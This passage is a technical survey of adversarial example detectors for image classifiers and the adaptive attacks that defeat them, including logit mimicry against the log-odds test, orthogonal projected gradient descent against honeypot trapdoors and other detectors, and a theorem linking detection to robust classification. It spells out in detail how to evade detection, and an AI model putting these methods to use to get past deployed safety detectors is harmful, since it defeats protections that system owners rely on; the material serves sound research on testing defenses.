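Δ̄ᵢ(x) = E_δ [ Δᵢ(x + δ) − Δᵢ(x) ],

and rescales it using the mean and standard deviation found on clean images for the same pair of classes. It flags the image if the shift for any class exceeds that pair's threshold. It can also guess the original label, by choosing the class whose shift exceeds its threshold by the most.

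Suppose a classifier scores an altered picture of a cat at 10 for "truck" and 7 for "cat", so the gap (cat minus truck) is −3. With noise added, the average scores become 6 and 8, and the gap becomes +2, a shift of 5. A picture of a real truck might score 12 and 2 without noise and average 11 and 2.5 with it. Its gap moves from −10 to −8.5, a shift of 1.5. If we ignore the rescaling, a threshold of 3 on the shift would separate the two images.

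Hosseini and colleagues cite the detector's published result as a 99% true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite 71.4% on the same dataset, for a wide residual network and an L∞ budget of 8/255. The figures probably come from different networks or attacks, so it is safer to compare each re-test with a baseline from the same experiment.

Roth and colleagues claimed robustness against white-box attackers, but most of their experiments used attacks that ignored the detector. Their one attack that accounted for the detector used expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many randomly altered copies of the image. They altered the copies by adding noise, so the resulting adversarial examples should keep their wrong label under noise. This attack worked better than the ordinary ones, but its success rate was still low.

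### Why the noise-aware attack failed

Tramèr and colleagues explained the failure by splitting the shift into two parts, Δ̄ᵢ(x) = s₁ + s₂, where

s₁ = E_δ [ z(x + δ)ᵢ − z(x + δ)_y ] and s₂ = z(x)_y − z(x)ᵢ.

The term s₁ is large when noise often changes the label, and s₂ is large when the classifier is very confident without noise. An attack that looks for the nearest adversarial example stops just past the decision boundary, where s₂ is small but noise easily changes the label. Projected gradient descent instead pushes the wrong label's score as high as the budget allows, which makes s₂ abnormally large.

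Averaging over noisy copies reduces s₁ but does not limit s₂. Suppose the attack produces an image whose wrong label leads by 40 points without noise and by 30 with it. Noise will rarely change that label, but the detector measures how far the scores move. The shift here is −30 + 40 = 10, so the detector flags the image. To evade it, an adversarial example needs an ordinary level of confidence as well as a label that is stable under noise.

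### Scores that imitate ordinary images

Hosseini and colleagues therefore stopped trying to maximise the wrong label's score. Their logit mimicry attack first collects the scores of ordinary images. For each class t, it averages the logits of the images that the classifier assigns to t, once without noise (hₜ) and once with noise (h′ₜ). It then changes the victim's image to minimise

α ‖z(x′) − hₜ‖ + (1 − α) ‖z(x′ + δ) − h′ₜ‖,

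with α set to 0.25. An altered cat then gets roughly the scores of an average truck, both with and without noise.

They also built a stronger detector to attack, a small neural network trained to tell clean images from adversarial ones using an image's logits and its average logits under noise. It can use any oddity in the logits, including ones that the log-odds test ignores. In the table, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. All the figures are for one classifier, a 56-layer residual network (ResNet-56) with 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, attacked with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

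| Detector | Attack | Flagged at 1% false positives | Flagged at 5% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds test | Detector-unaware | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| Log-odds test | Averaged over noise | 3.6% | 48.8% |
| Log-odds test | Logit mimicry | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Network trained on detector-unaware attacks | Detector-unaware | 99.9% | 100% |
| Network trained on detector-unaware attacks | Averaged over noise | 74.9% | 93.5% |
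| Network trained on detector-unaware attacks | Logit mimicry | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Network trained on mimicry attacks | Logit mimicry | 26.6% | 62.7% |
| Network trained on mimicry attacks | Mimicry plus detector loss | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Network retrained over 25 rounds | Logit mimicry | 49.4% | 83.1% |
| Network retrained over 25 rounds | Mimicry plus detector loss | 0.6% | 2.9% |

Mimicry reduced the detection rate to below the false-positive rate, so the detectors flagged attacks less often than ordinary photographs. At one setting, the noise-averaged attack was also more effective than its reputation suggests. It left the log-odds test with 48.8% detection at a 5% false-positive rate but only 3.6% at 1%. With ten times as much noise, the test still caught 58.4% at 1%, so a defender could have recovered much of the loss by changing the noise level, but mimicry worked at every noise level tested.

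Training the detector on mimicry attacks raised its detection of them to 62.7% at a 5% false-positive rate, so the imitation was not perfect. Hosseini and colleagues then added the detector's loss, −log p(benign), to the mimicry loss, where p(benign) is the detector's probability that the image is clean. Detection fell to 1.7%, and every attacked image still fooled the classifier.

They also ran 25 rounds in which they attacked the current detector, then trained it further on 1,000 of the new adversarial examples and 1,000 clean images. The final detector caught 83.1% of plain mimicry attacks but only 2.9% of new attacks aimed at it. All the new attacks fooled the classifier, so robust accuracy with detection was at most about 3%.

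Hosseini and colleagues conclude that no detector can rely on the statistics of logits. Their experiments support this for an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, but they tried only one small type of detector network and left the classifier unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues point out that making an image match another class's logits is hard when the classifier is adversarially trained. They thought matching would probably fail against a log-odds test on such a classifier, and left open whether a better attack exists.

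### Thirteen defenses and their own tests

Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defenses from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, taking one for each distinct idea. The designers of all thirteen claimed white-box robustness. At least five of the defenses can flag an input: the log-odds test; a generative classifier with an added detection step; a check on the consistency of speech transcripts over time; asymmetrical adversarial training; and *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, which resembles the log-odds test. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all the designers, and every group acknowledged that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply.

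Their attack on the log-odds test was simpler than Roth and colleagues' own. Instead of class averages, they took the logits of one ordinary image xₜ from another class and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖².

Tramèr and colleagues used the designers' released code on CIFAR-10, again with a budget of 8/255. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the examples when it used one source of noise. A much slower version with ten sources caught 10%, because each extra check adds false alarms, so the designer has to loosen the thresholds. They then averaged the logit-matching loss over noisy copies, and detection fell to 0%.

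The generative classifier is much more complicated. For each possible label, an encoder network generates ten random descriptions of the image, and two decoder networks try to reconstruct the image and the label from them. The label's score combines four terms. The detection step rejects an image if its class probabilities are too far from the average for training images with the same label. Standard attacks had done poorly in the designers' tests, even with a budget of 0.5 on MNIST. With that budget, an attacker can erase the digit by turning every pixel the same mid-grey, so no classifier can stay accurate. The attacks' failure to reduce accuracy to zero was therefore evidence that they were too weak.

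Tramèr and colleagues got further by trying thousands of random changes to the image. At a budget of 0.3, this alone reduced the MNIST model's accuracy to below 50%. It worked because the model estimates its scores from only ten random samples, so the scores have high variance. Tramèr and colleagues had also guessed that the four terms would not matter equally, so attacking one might be enough. They had guessed too that an attacker who had beaten the classifier would need only small adjustments to its logits to pass the detection step.

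A third defense, k-Winners-Take-All, is not a detector but failed for a related reason. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the scores jump and the gradient becomes useless. The designers ran gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. They treated transfer from a separately trained copy as the strongest black-box attack and did not try attacks that query the defended model directly. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random shifts of the image, which smoothed out the jumps. Their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, which is lower than adversarial training alone would have achieved.

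None of these attacks needed a new technique. Designers had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense, without adjusting it for their own defense. Many had also chosen what Tramèr and colleagues call an inconsistent loss, one whose best possible value does not guarantee a successful attack. More steps or computing power cannot fix such a loss, because even a perfect search could still find an image that fails as an attack. The noise-averaged attack on the log-odds test used an inconsistent loss.

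### A detector that follows an image through the network

*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023) proposed a detector for residual networks, which process an image in a series of blocks. Each block adds a correction to the previous block's output: xₘ₊₁ = xₘ + rₘ(xₘ). The corrections trace a path from the image to its label. An adversarial example starts near the images of one class and ends among those of another, so it must leave the usual path at some block.

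For each block, the detector records the average squared size of the correction and the cosine of its angle with a fixed direction. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies the image as clean or adversarial. Karkar and colleagues also trained some classifiers to move images as little as possible between blocks, intending to make the paths of clean images more alike. In their main tests, the attacker did not know about the detector. On a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 98.6% of successful C&W examples without the special training and 98.7% with it.

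They ran two adaptive tests on the same network and dataset. For the black-box test, they treated "detected" as an extra class, started from C&W examples that the detector had caught, and searched for versions that kept the wrong label without being flagged. With up to 10,000 queries per image, this succeeded for 16.5% of 1,700 examples on the ordinary network and 6.8% on the specially trained one. The other test used knowledge of the detector's features. It first searched for a set of features z* that the random forest would accept, then looked for an image x* that produced them, by minimising

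−L(N(x*), y) + c₁ ‖D(x*) − z*‖ + c₂ ‖x* − x‖.

Here L(N(x*), y) is the classifier's loss on the true label and D(x*) is the image's features. On the specially trained network, 14% of the previously detected examples evaded detection.

Karkar and colleagues' black-box attack lowers detection to about 82% on the ordinary network, although they conclude that detection falls to 85% at worst. Their figure fits the specially trained network, since 86% of 98.7% is about 85%.

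Both figures come from the designers' own attacks, and the designers say the feature attack could probably be improved. A more basic problem is that the search for z* considers only which features the random forest accepts, so it can choose values that no image near the original could produce. The attacks on the log-odds test copied scores that real images had produced. An attacker could instead copy the features of an ordinary image from the target class, which the detector would very probably accept. Karkar and colleagues modelled their attack on Carlini and Wagner's attack on kernel density estimation, so this may be another case of reusing an attack that suited a different detector.

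The random forest also makes the attacker's work harder because it has no gradient. A standard way round this is backward pass differentiable approximation, in which the attacker runs the real component forwards but computes the gradient through a smooth imitation of it. Karkar and colleagues mention existing attacks designed for random forests as another option. However, some of their choices made the test easier for the attacker, such as attacking a single random forest when their best detector combines a general forest with others trained for each class.

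### USAD and its two adaptive tests

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) returned to testing a whole batch of queries at once. The maximum mean discrepancy, when applied to a classifier's internal features, mainly detects a shift in their average, whereas USAD tests for changes in their spread. It compares a batch of recent queries with a reference set of clean images and sets its threshold by the same random reshuffling, so that it flags at most 5% of clean batches.

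USAD combines two measurements. Variance discrepancy (VD) is the squared difference between the spread of features in the batch and in the reference set. The spread is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of images, so if the average similarity is 0.3 in the reference set and 0.5 in the batch, VD is (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04. For perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), USAD adds slight noise to each image 200 times, records how the image's features vary together, and compares these patterns between the batch and the reference set. USAD weights the two measurements by how much they vary, and vary together, on clean images.

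For the main adaptive test, Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector. The attack uses projected gradient descent to maximise

Σ L(f(xᵢ + ζᵢ), cᵢ) − T(X, {xᵢ + ζᵢ}),

where L is the classifier's loss, cᵢ is the true label, ζᵢ is the change to image i, X is the clean data and T is the statistic under attack. The results are for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 4/255, and every image in the batch is adversarial.

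| Statistic | Unaware attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 10 images | Unaware attack, 50 images | Adaptive attack, 50 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VD | 100% | 18.6% | 100% | 61.4% |
| PCD | 48.6% | 38.8% | 100% | 91.4% |
| USAD | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 100% |

With 20 images, USAD still caught 99.8% of the batches, but each part was much easier to evade alone than the combination. Perhaps changes that hide an image from one measurement expose it to the other, or perhaps the attack was not good enough to evade both. Zhou and colleagues report using five steps for their iterative attacks, each a fifth of the budget, which leaves an attack little room to change direction after it fools the classifier. The loss also has no constant to balance its two terms, although a poor balance had spoiled Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout.

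In a harder test, reported in an appendix to the same paper, Zhou and colleagues ran a C&W attack for 200 steps with an added loss for evading the detector. USAD caught only 44.8% of batches of 50, so more than half passed although they contained only attacks. PCD alone caught 41.5%, and a recent single-input detector caught none of the images. Zhou and colleagues present the result as a success for USAD.

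Part of the drop may be due to the small size of the changes, rather than to the extra steps and the evasion loss. The C&W attack keeps its changes small, and the mean L2 distance here was only 0.072. USAD has difficulty with small changes even when the attack doesn't try to evade it. With a budget of 1/255, it caught 52.8% of batches of ordinary C&W attacks. A real attacker can also make small changes, so the lower figure is still the relevant one.

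An attacker can also hide among ordinary users. When Zhou and colleagues made one image in a batch of 50 adversarial, with a budget of 8/255, USAD flagged 5.0% of the batches, no more than its allowed false-alarm rate. With 10 adversarial images among 1,000, it flagged 6.7%. These images were not designed to evade the detector. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and present USAD as a monitor for streams of queries, to be used alongside single-input detectors. The 5% limit on false alarms also depends on the reference images resembling the real traffic. On a newer set of clean pictures of the same ten classes, VD raised false alarms on 9.75% of batches and PCD on 7.77%.

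All of these rates come from Zhou and colleagues' own attacks. In their setting, 44.8% is an upper limit on USAD's worst-case detection rate against an attacker who knows the detector and can fill a batch, and a better-tuned attack might lower it.

### Whether a program can do the attacker's work

Tramèr and colleagues conclude from their thirteen cases that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". No single strategy would have broken all the defenses, and each attack required someone to work out which part of the defense mattered and choose a loss to suit it.

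The two later detectors let us check this claim, because their designers also tested them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is widely used to compare classifiers and is not adjusted to the defense. Karkar and colleagues' detector caught 100% of the AutoAttack examples that fooled the classifier, on all three networks. USAD caught every batch of 50 on CIFAR-10 once the budget reached 2/255. The designers' adaptive attacks were imperfect, but they exposed weaknesses that AutoAttack had missed. So a fixed set of attacks on the classifier is not an adequate test of a detector, as Tramèr and colleagues would have predicted.

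Their claim is less convincing if it covers every possible program. They call logit matching very simple and effective against multiple defenses, and a program could easily try it on any detector that reads a classifier's scores. The program could also take more steps, restart from random points and average the gradient over noise. Such a program would have broken the log-odds test, although it might not have broken the generative classifier.

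An AI system that reads a defense's code and writes a new loss for it would be doing the tuning that Tramèr and colleagues consider necessary, so their evidence from fixed strategies does not tell us whether it would succeed. A new defense would be a fairer test of such a system than their thirteen, because the attacks on those and their code have been public since 2020, and a model trained on them might only be repeating what it had seen. If the system finds an input that is misclassified and not flagged, anyone can check it, but if it finds nothing, someone still has to judge whether the attack was good enough.

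## The honeypot detector and three others broken in 2021

Tramèr and colleagues designed a separate attack for each of the thirteen defenses they studied. A year later, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) evaded four recent detectors with one general method, which changes a few lines of projected gradient descent. They describe it in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. Carlini, a member of both groups, had first used the idea in 2020 against the honeypot defense.

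### Weaknesses planted on purpose

In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy that a defender leaves exposed so that intruders attack it and give themselves away. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, train decoy weaknesses into the classifier itself and call them trapdoors. For each label t the designer chooses a pattern δ, which in the main version is five small squares scattered across the image, and blends it faintly into copies of the training images. Inside the squares, a pixel x becomes

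x′ = (1 − κ) · x + κ · δ, with κ = 0.1,

so a pixel of value 100 under a pattern value of 200 becomes 110. The classifier learns to give the clean images their true labels and to give every image with the pattern the label t.

The designer then records a signature Sₜ for each trapdoor. This is the average of the activations h(x), taken from the layer just before the output, over many images that contain the pattern. When the classifier gives a new image the label t, the detector computes the cosine similarity

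cos(h(x), Sₜ) = h(x) · Sₜ / (‖h(x)‖ ‖Sₜ‖)

and flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold. A value near 1 means that the same units are active in the same proportions. Shan and colleagues expected gradient descent to find the trapdoor because it offers a shorter route to the label t than any natural weakness. An adversarial example would then produce the trapdoor's activations even if it did not contain the squares.

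Attackers who did not know about the trapdoors behaved as predicted. With a trapdoor for every label, Shan and colleagues detected at least 94% of adversarial examples at a 5% false-positive rate, across six attacks and four datasets. One dataset, for face recognition, covered 1,283 people, each with their own trapdoor. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most about one percentage point.

They also tested attackers who tried to remove the trapdoors. An attacker who knew a trapdoor exactly could train it out of a copy of the model and build adversarial examples on the copy, but at most 6.7% of these worked on the original. At most 3% of examples built on a model that had never contained a trapdoor worked. Planting the trapdoors had changed the classifier too much for attacks to transfer.

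The paper proves that an input with activations close enough to those of a trapdoored image will very probably receive the label t. The argument also requires that an attacker will always follow the trapdoor, which Shan and colleagues state they have not proved. An attacker can therefore work on the trapdoored model directly and look for adversarial examples with other activations.

### Carlini's attack and the designers' reply

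After a conference had accepted the paper, Carlini offered to test the defense. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, began with the usual weighted loss, maximising

J(x′) − λ · cos(h(x′), S),

where J is the classifier's error on the true label. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, 100 steps and λ = 8, the detector's AUC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Its lowest AUC against earlier attacks had been 0.97. He found λ = 8 by trial, since 5 was too small and 10 too large. The designers had tried the same loss without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference.

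He then dropped λ and alternated between steps against the classifier and steps against the detector. This lowered the AUC to 0.02, which means the detector nearly always gave the adversarial image a lower suspicion score than the clean one. At a 10% false-positive rate, the detector caught none of the attacks. The work took two and a half hours, from his first look at the code to the final break.

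Keeping the signature S secret does not protect the detector either. If ordinary attacks fall into the trapdoor, an attacker can run some and average the resulting activations to estimate S. Carlini also sketches a more general argument, which supposes that an attacker can find two adversarial examples for each image, with activations at right angles to each other, and submits one at random. He argues that the detector can catch at most half of these inputs, because a signature close to one activation will be far from the other. The argument requires a detection threshold above about 0.71, because a signature halfway between the two activations would have that cosine similarity with both.

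The designers responded with two changes in the final version of their paper. The detector compares only a random subset of the activations, which the owner can change at any time, and the model can have several trapdoors for each label. On MNIST, Carlini's attack with a known signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the original design, and about 40% of the time when the detector used a random 5% of the activations. Adding trapdoors made little difference to that attack. When the attacker had to estimate the signatures, the two changes together reduced success to below 40%. Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary and accepted that both attacks had effectively broken the basic version. Carlini left the amended defense for others to test, and it was the first target of the 2021 paper.

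### Why a single weight can fail

Attackers have usually run joint attacks by minimising a weighted sum,

L(x′) + λ · D(x′),

where L is the classifier's loss for the label the attacker wants and D is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector flags the image. Bryniarski and colleagues identify the main way in which this fails as perturbation waste. An adversarial example wastes its budget when it meets one condition with room to spare and still fails the other. An image might have a detector score of −5, when anything below 0 would do, and still have its original label.

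A two-pixel example shows how λ causes this. Suppose the gradient of L is (1, 0) and the gradient of D is (−0.8, 0.6). Each step moves the image against the weighted sum of the two, (1 − 0.8λ, 0.6λ). A small step lowers L only if λ is below 1.25, and lowers D only if λ is above 0.8, so any λ between 0.8 and 1.25 lowers both.

But the gradients change size during the search. The usual classifier loss is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the attacker's label, and its gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − p. If the gradient is (1, 0) when p is close to 0, it is about (0.1, 0) when p reaches 0.9. Improving both scores then requires a λ between 0.08 and 0.125, a range that does not overlap the one for p close to 0.

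With λ = 1, the search stops raising p at 0.2, because each later step lowers p to reduce the detector's score. It ends with an image that is well hidden from the detector but that the classifier still labels correctly. With λ = 0.1, the detector's score rises until p is almost 0.9, and by then the attack may have used up its budget. A value such as 0.5 could work by letting the score rise early and bringing it down later, and the value of 8 that Carlini picked by hand worked against the honeypot. But the attacker has to find such a value by trial, and in the worst case none exists. Carlini and Wagner's function G had reduced the problem by putting the two scores on one scale.

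### Selective and orthogonal steps

The simpler remedy is selective gradient descent, which never adds the two losses. If the classifier does not yet give the image the attacker's label, the next step lowers only L. If it does, the next step lowers only D. The attack therefore needs no λ, and the relative size of the two gradients does not matter.

Selective steps can still undo each other. In the example above, a step of size α against the classifier's gradient (1, 0) lowers L by α but raises D by 0.8α, and the next detector step has to win that back. Orthogonal gradient descent avoids this by first removing the part of the classifier's gradient that would affect the detector:

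∇L − (∇L · ∇D / ‖∇D‖²) ∇D.

Here ∇L · ∇D is −0.8 and ∇D has length 1, so the part to remove is −0.8 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.64, −0.48). This leaves (0.36, 0.48). Its dot product with the detector's gradient is −0.288 + 0.288 = 0, so a small step in this direction leaves the detector's score unchanged to first order. The step lowers L by only 0.36α, but the detector step that follows doesn't have to undo its effect on the detector's score. Once the image has the attacker's label, the attack instead removes the part of the detector's gradient that would affect the classifier, leaving (0, 0.6).

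Anyone re-implementing the attack should work from this description rather than from the formula Bryniarski and colleagues print. Their text describes the same step, but the formula, read in the usual notation, subtracts the wrong projection. In the example, the formula gives (1.8, 0), which is just a longer step against the classifier.

### The other three detectors

Dense Layer Analysis, introduced in *DLA* (Sperl, Kao and colleagues, 2019), resembles the second-network detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017. It collects the activations of all the classifier's dense layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. A separate "alarm" network learns to tell the activations of clean images from those of adversarial ones.

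The designers report mainly F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that are adversarial with the share of adversarial images that the detector flags. On CIFAR-10, alarm networks trained and tested on the same attack scored between 0.73 and 0.86. A detector that flags everything scores 0.67 on a test set that is half adversarial, so these scores are less impressive than they look. The score for the C&W attack, averaged over alarm networks trained on different attacks, was only 0.50. This result poorly supports the designers' claim that the method will most likely detect attacks not yet invented.

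Sperl and colleagues ran an adaptive attack using Carlini and Wagner's 2017 loss. It succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 84.1% on CIFAR-10. They still counted the result as a large improvement in security, because the mean L2 distance on CIFAR-10 had risen from 0.14 to 5.06. Spread evenly over an image, a distance of 5.06 changes each colour value by about 23 steps out of 255, which people would probably notice. Either the detector forced the attacker to change the image that much, or the attack was inefficient.

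Tian and colleagues' Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) is based on an idea similar to the log-odds test's, that an adversarial example's label is less stable than an ordinary image's. SID detects adversarial examples from the difference between two classifiers' predictions for each class. The second classifier has the same structure as the first, but its input first passes through a layer that splits the image into coarse and fine detail (a wavelet transform) and reweights the parts. This shifts the second classifier's decision boundaries slightly. Tian and colleagues expected adversarial examples to lie near sharply curved parts of a boundary, where a small shift often changes the predicted class. They reported an AUC of at least 0.95 against every attack they tried.

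The last detector uses a method from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. Liu and colleagues reasoned that an adversarial change, like a hidden message, disturbs the normal relations between neighbouring pixels. Their SPAM features measure how often one difference between neighbouring pixels follows another, such as a difference of 2 coming after a difference of 0 when reading from left to right. With differences from −3 to 3, there are 49 such frequencies. The detector averages them over the four horizontal and vertical directions and separately over the four diagonal ones, which gives 98 numbers per image. Liu and colleagues tested it on ImageNet because smaller images contain too few pixel pairs for reliable frequencies.

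Counting differences involves rounding, which has no useful gradient, so Bryniarski and colleagues computed the gradient through a smooth approximation. They also replaced the original final classifier, an ensemble without a usable gradient, with a small neural network. Their result therefore shows that an attacker can imitate ordinary SPAM features, but it is weaker evidence about the exact detector Liu and colleagues published.

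### Success at a fixed false-positive rate

Bryniarski and colleagues measure an attack's success rate with the detector's threshold set to flag N% of clean images. This rate, written SR@N, is the share of attacks in which the classifier gives the attacker's label and the detector does not flag the image. If the classifier gives the attacker's label every time and the detector flags 6% of the attacked images, SR@5 is 94%. It could also be 94% if the classifier resists 6% of the attacks and the detector flags none. In both cases, robust accuracy with detection is at most 6%. The attacker's label is a wrong one chosen at random, which is harder to achieve than just any wrong label.

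They report success at false positive rates of 5% and 50%. A detector that rejects half of all clean images is unusable, but the 50% setting shows how ordinary the attacked images look to the detector. If it could not distinguish them from clean images, they would pass half the time. A success rate above 50% means that they pass more often than clean images do.

| Detector | Steps | ε = 0.01, SR@5 | ε = 0.01, SR@50 | ε = 8/255, SR@5 | ε = 8/255, SR@50 |
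| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeypot | Selective | 99.8% | 50.5% | 99.6% | 62.8% |
| Honeypot | Orthogonal | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Selective | 83% | 44.1% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Orthogonal | 37.4% | 16.3% | 100% | 71.8% |
| SID | Selective | 91.1% | 49.1% | 100% | 88.6% |
| SID | Orthogonal | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| SPAM | Orthogonal | 98.8% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

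The SPAM results are for ImageNet and the others are for CIFAR-10. At the usual budget of 8/255 and a 5% false-positive rate, the attack succeeded every time against all four detectors. It also worked against the amended honeypot, which chooses activations at random. This may be because an image whose activations differ enough from the whole signature also differs from it on most random subsets.

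The paper reports inconsistent attack success rates against the honeypot at a 50% false-positive rate. The text gives a rate above 99.9%, while the table gives 92% or 93% for orthogonal steps and much less for selective ones. The defense fails on either figure, but the table's lower figures are safer to cite.

Bryniarski and colleagues found it difficult to push the SPAM detector's score for an adversarial image below that of the original image. Their attack brought the scores of adversarial images down to about the level of clean ones but not much lower, which fits a success rate close to 50% in the strict setting.

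Orthogonal steps worked better than selective steps against the honeypot and SID, but selective steps succeeded more than twice as often against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget. This may be because an orthogonal step keeps only a small part of the original gradient when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions. A tester should therefore try both. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their attack blindly to future defenses.

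They compare these results with the attack success rates in the designers' papers. For the honeypot at ε = 0.01 and a 5% false-positive rate, success rose from a reported 2% to 100%. The corresponding reported rates were 3% for SPAM, at most 9% for SID and at most 13% for Dense Layer Analysis. These low starting figures exaggerate the change somewhat, because they seem to omit the designers' strongest published adaptive tests. Shan and colleagues had already reported about 40% success against their amended defense on MNIST, and Sperl and colleagues had reported 84.1% on CIFAR-10.

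The new attack on Dense Layer Analysis improved on the designers' own test mainly by changing the image less. An L∞ budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image limits the L2 distance to about 1.74, roughly a third of the 5.06 in the designers' test. Most of the distortion they had attributed to their detector was therefore due to an inefficient attack.

Bryniarski and colleagues sent adversarial images to the designers of the honeypot and of Dense Layer Analysis, who checked them and confirmed that the attacks worked.

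### A 2026 detector that moves between networks

Designers still build detectors that read a classifier's activations. Such a detector stops working when its owner replaces the classifier, because the new network's activations mean different things. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) try to transfer the detector to the new classifier instead of training another.

GraphRectify takes activations from four stages of the classifier and compresses each into a list of 128 numbers, called a node. It computes how similar the four nodes are to one another, lets similar nodes exchange information, and produces a probability that the image is adversarial. When the classifier changes, these later steps stay fixed, and only the compression step and a set of small correction networks learn from the new classifier. Each correction network can change each of the 128 numbers by at most 0.1.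 It compares the new classifier's node with the old classifier's node for the same image, so the owner has to keep running the old classifier as well.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector on three datasets and three changes of network, using four attacks with a budget of 8/255 that targeted both the classifier and the detector. Reusing the old detector unchanged gave a mean AUC of 0.299, far worse than guessing. GraphRectify reached 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. Its advantage was largest on SVHN and reversed when only 1% of the training data was available. At a fixed threshold, the detector's accuracy against its designers' own attacks was 70.8%.

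All four attacks maximise the classifier's error minus the detector's loss, with both weights fixed at 1.0. A weighted sum like this can waste the budget, and the results suggest that it did. The detector's AUC was 0.836 against a single-step attack and 0.912 against an attack with 100 steps. A longer search should make evasion easier, so the attacks are probably maximising the wrong quantity. The error on the true label keeps growing after the classifier is already wrong, so extra steps can increase that error while making the image easier to detect. The attacks did fool the classifier, whose accuracy fell to 9%.

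The way the software computes gradients may also have weakened the attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe the old network's nodes as "detached", both during training and in the finished detector, which means that the software treats them as constants when it calculates a gradient. If the attack code kept this setting, the attacker's gradient left out everything that reaches the detector through the old network. Attacks on the detector trained from scratch would not have this problem, so the comparison would favour GraphRectify.

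Vashagh and Razavi-Far list stronger adaptive attacks as future work. They give no detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, so readers can't compare GraphRectify with the four detectors in the table. Testing it against attacks that use selective and orthogonal steps, with gradients through both networks, would provide that comparison and show how much of the 0.877 depends on the weighted loss.

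## Fourteen detection claims checked against a theorem

Every re-test so far needed someone to study a detector and write an attack for it, but Tramèr offers a check that needs no attack. He proved that anyone with a detector that works against changes of size ε can use it to build a classifier that works against changes of size ε/2. The best results in robust classification are well established, so a reader can convert a detection claim into a classification claim and compare it with them.

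He illustrates this with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. Defense A is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255. Defense B is a detector with 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. Specialists would doubt the claim for A at once, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at that budget. The claim for B is harder to judge, because no detector has withstood attacks long enough to provide a reliable comparison. By the theorem, the two claims are equivalent, apart from computing time.

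### Building a classifier from a detector

Suppose a detector mislabels or rejects a share α of clean inputs, and its robust risk with detection at distance ε is β. The classifier that Tramèr builds from it has a clean error of at most α, and a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, the classifier works as follows:

- Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, output that label.
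- If the detector rejects x̂, search for an input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector does not reject, and output the label of x′.
- If there is no such x′, output a random label.

To see why this works, take a clean input x with true label y on which the detector is robust. The detector labels x correctly, and it gives every input within ε of x either the label y or a rejection. The attacker now moves x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. If the detector gives x̂ a label, that label is y. If it rejects x̂, the search cannot come back empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other x′ instead, but by the triangle inequality

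d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so x′ is still close enough to x that its label has to be y. The classifier is therefore right wherever the detector is robust. It also copies the detector's label on every clean input that the detector accepts, so clean accuracy does not fall.

The search makes this classifier too slow to run. At a detector budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can move by up to 4 steps either way during the search, so there are up to 9³⁰⁷² images to try. Gradient descent is much faster but can miss the inputs the search needs to find. An incomplete search could still help a tester, although Tramèr doesn't propose this use. If the search starts from a rejected image within ε/2 of the original and ends at an accepted image with a wrong label, that image lies within ε of the original and is a successful joint attack.

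Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. A receiver who gets 110 knows there was an error, so the code detects up to two flipped bits. It corrects only one, because a receiver who picks the nearest valid word will read 110 as 111 even if the sender transmitted 000. In general, a code that detects n errors can correct n/2. In the theorem, clean images correspond to valid words and the attacker's change corresponds to the flipped bits.

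The same factor of two appears on MNIST. No classifier is robust at an L∞ budget of 0.5, because an attacker can turn every digit into a grey square, but a detector can reject grey squares. The detector reaches its limit at a budget of 1.0, where the attacker can turn a 3 into a real 8.

### Building a detector from a classifier

The theorem has a converse. Tramèr turns a classifier with robust risk β at ε/2 into a detector whose robust risk with detection is at most β at ε. The detector rejects x̂ if the classifier gives any input within ε/2 of x̂ a different label from x̂, and otherwise returns the classifier's label for x̂.

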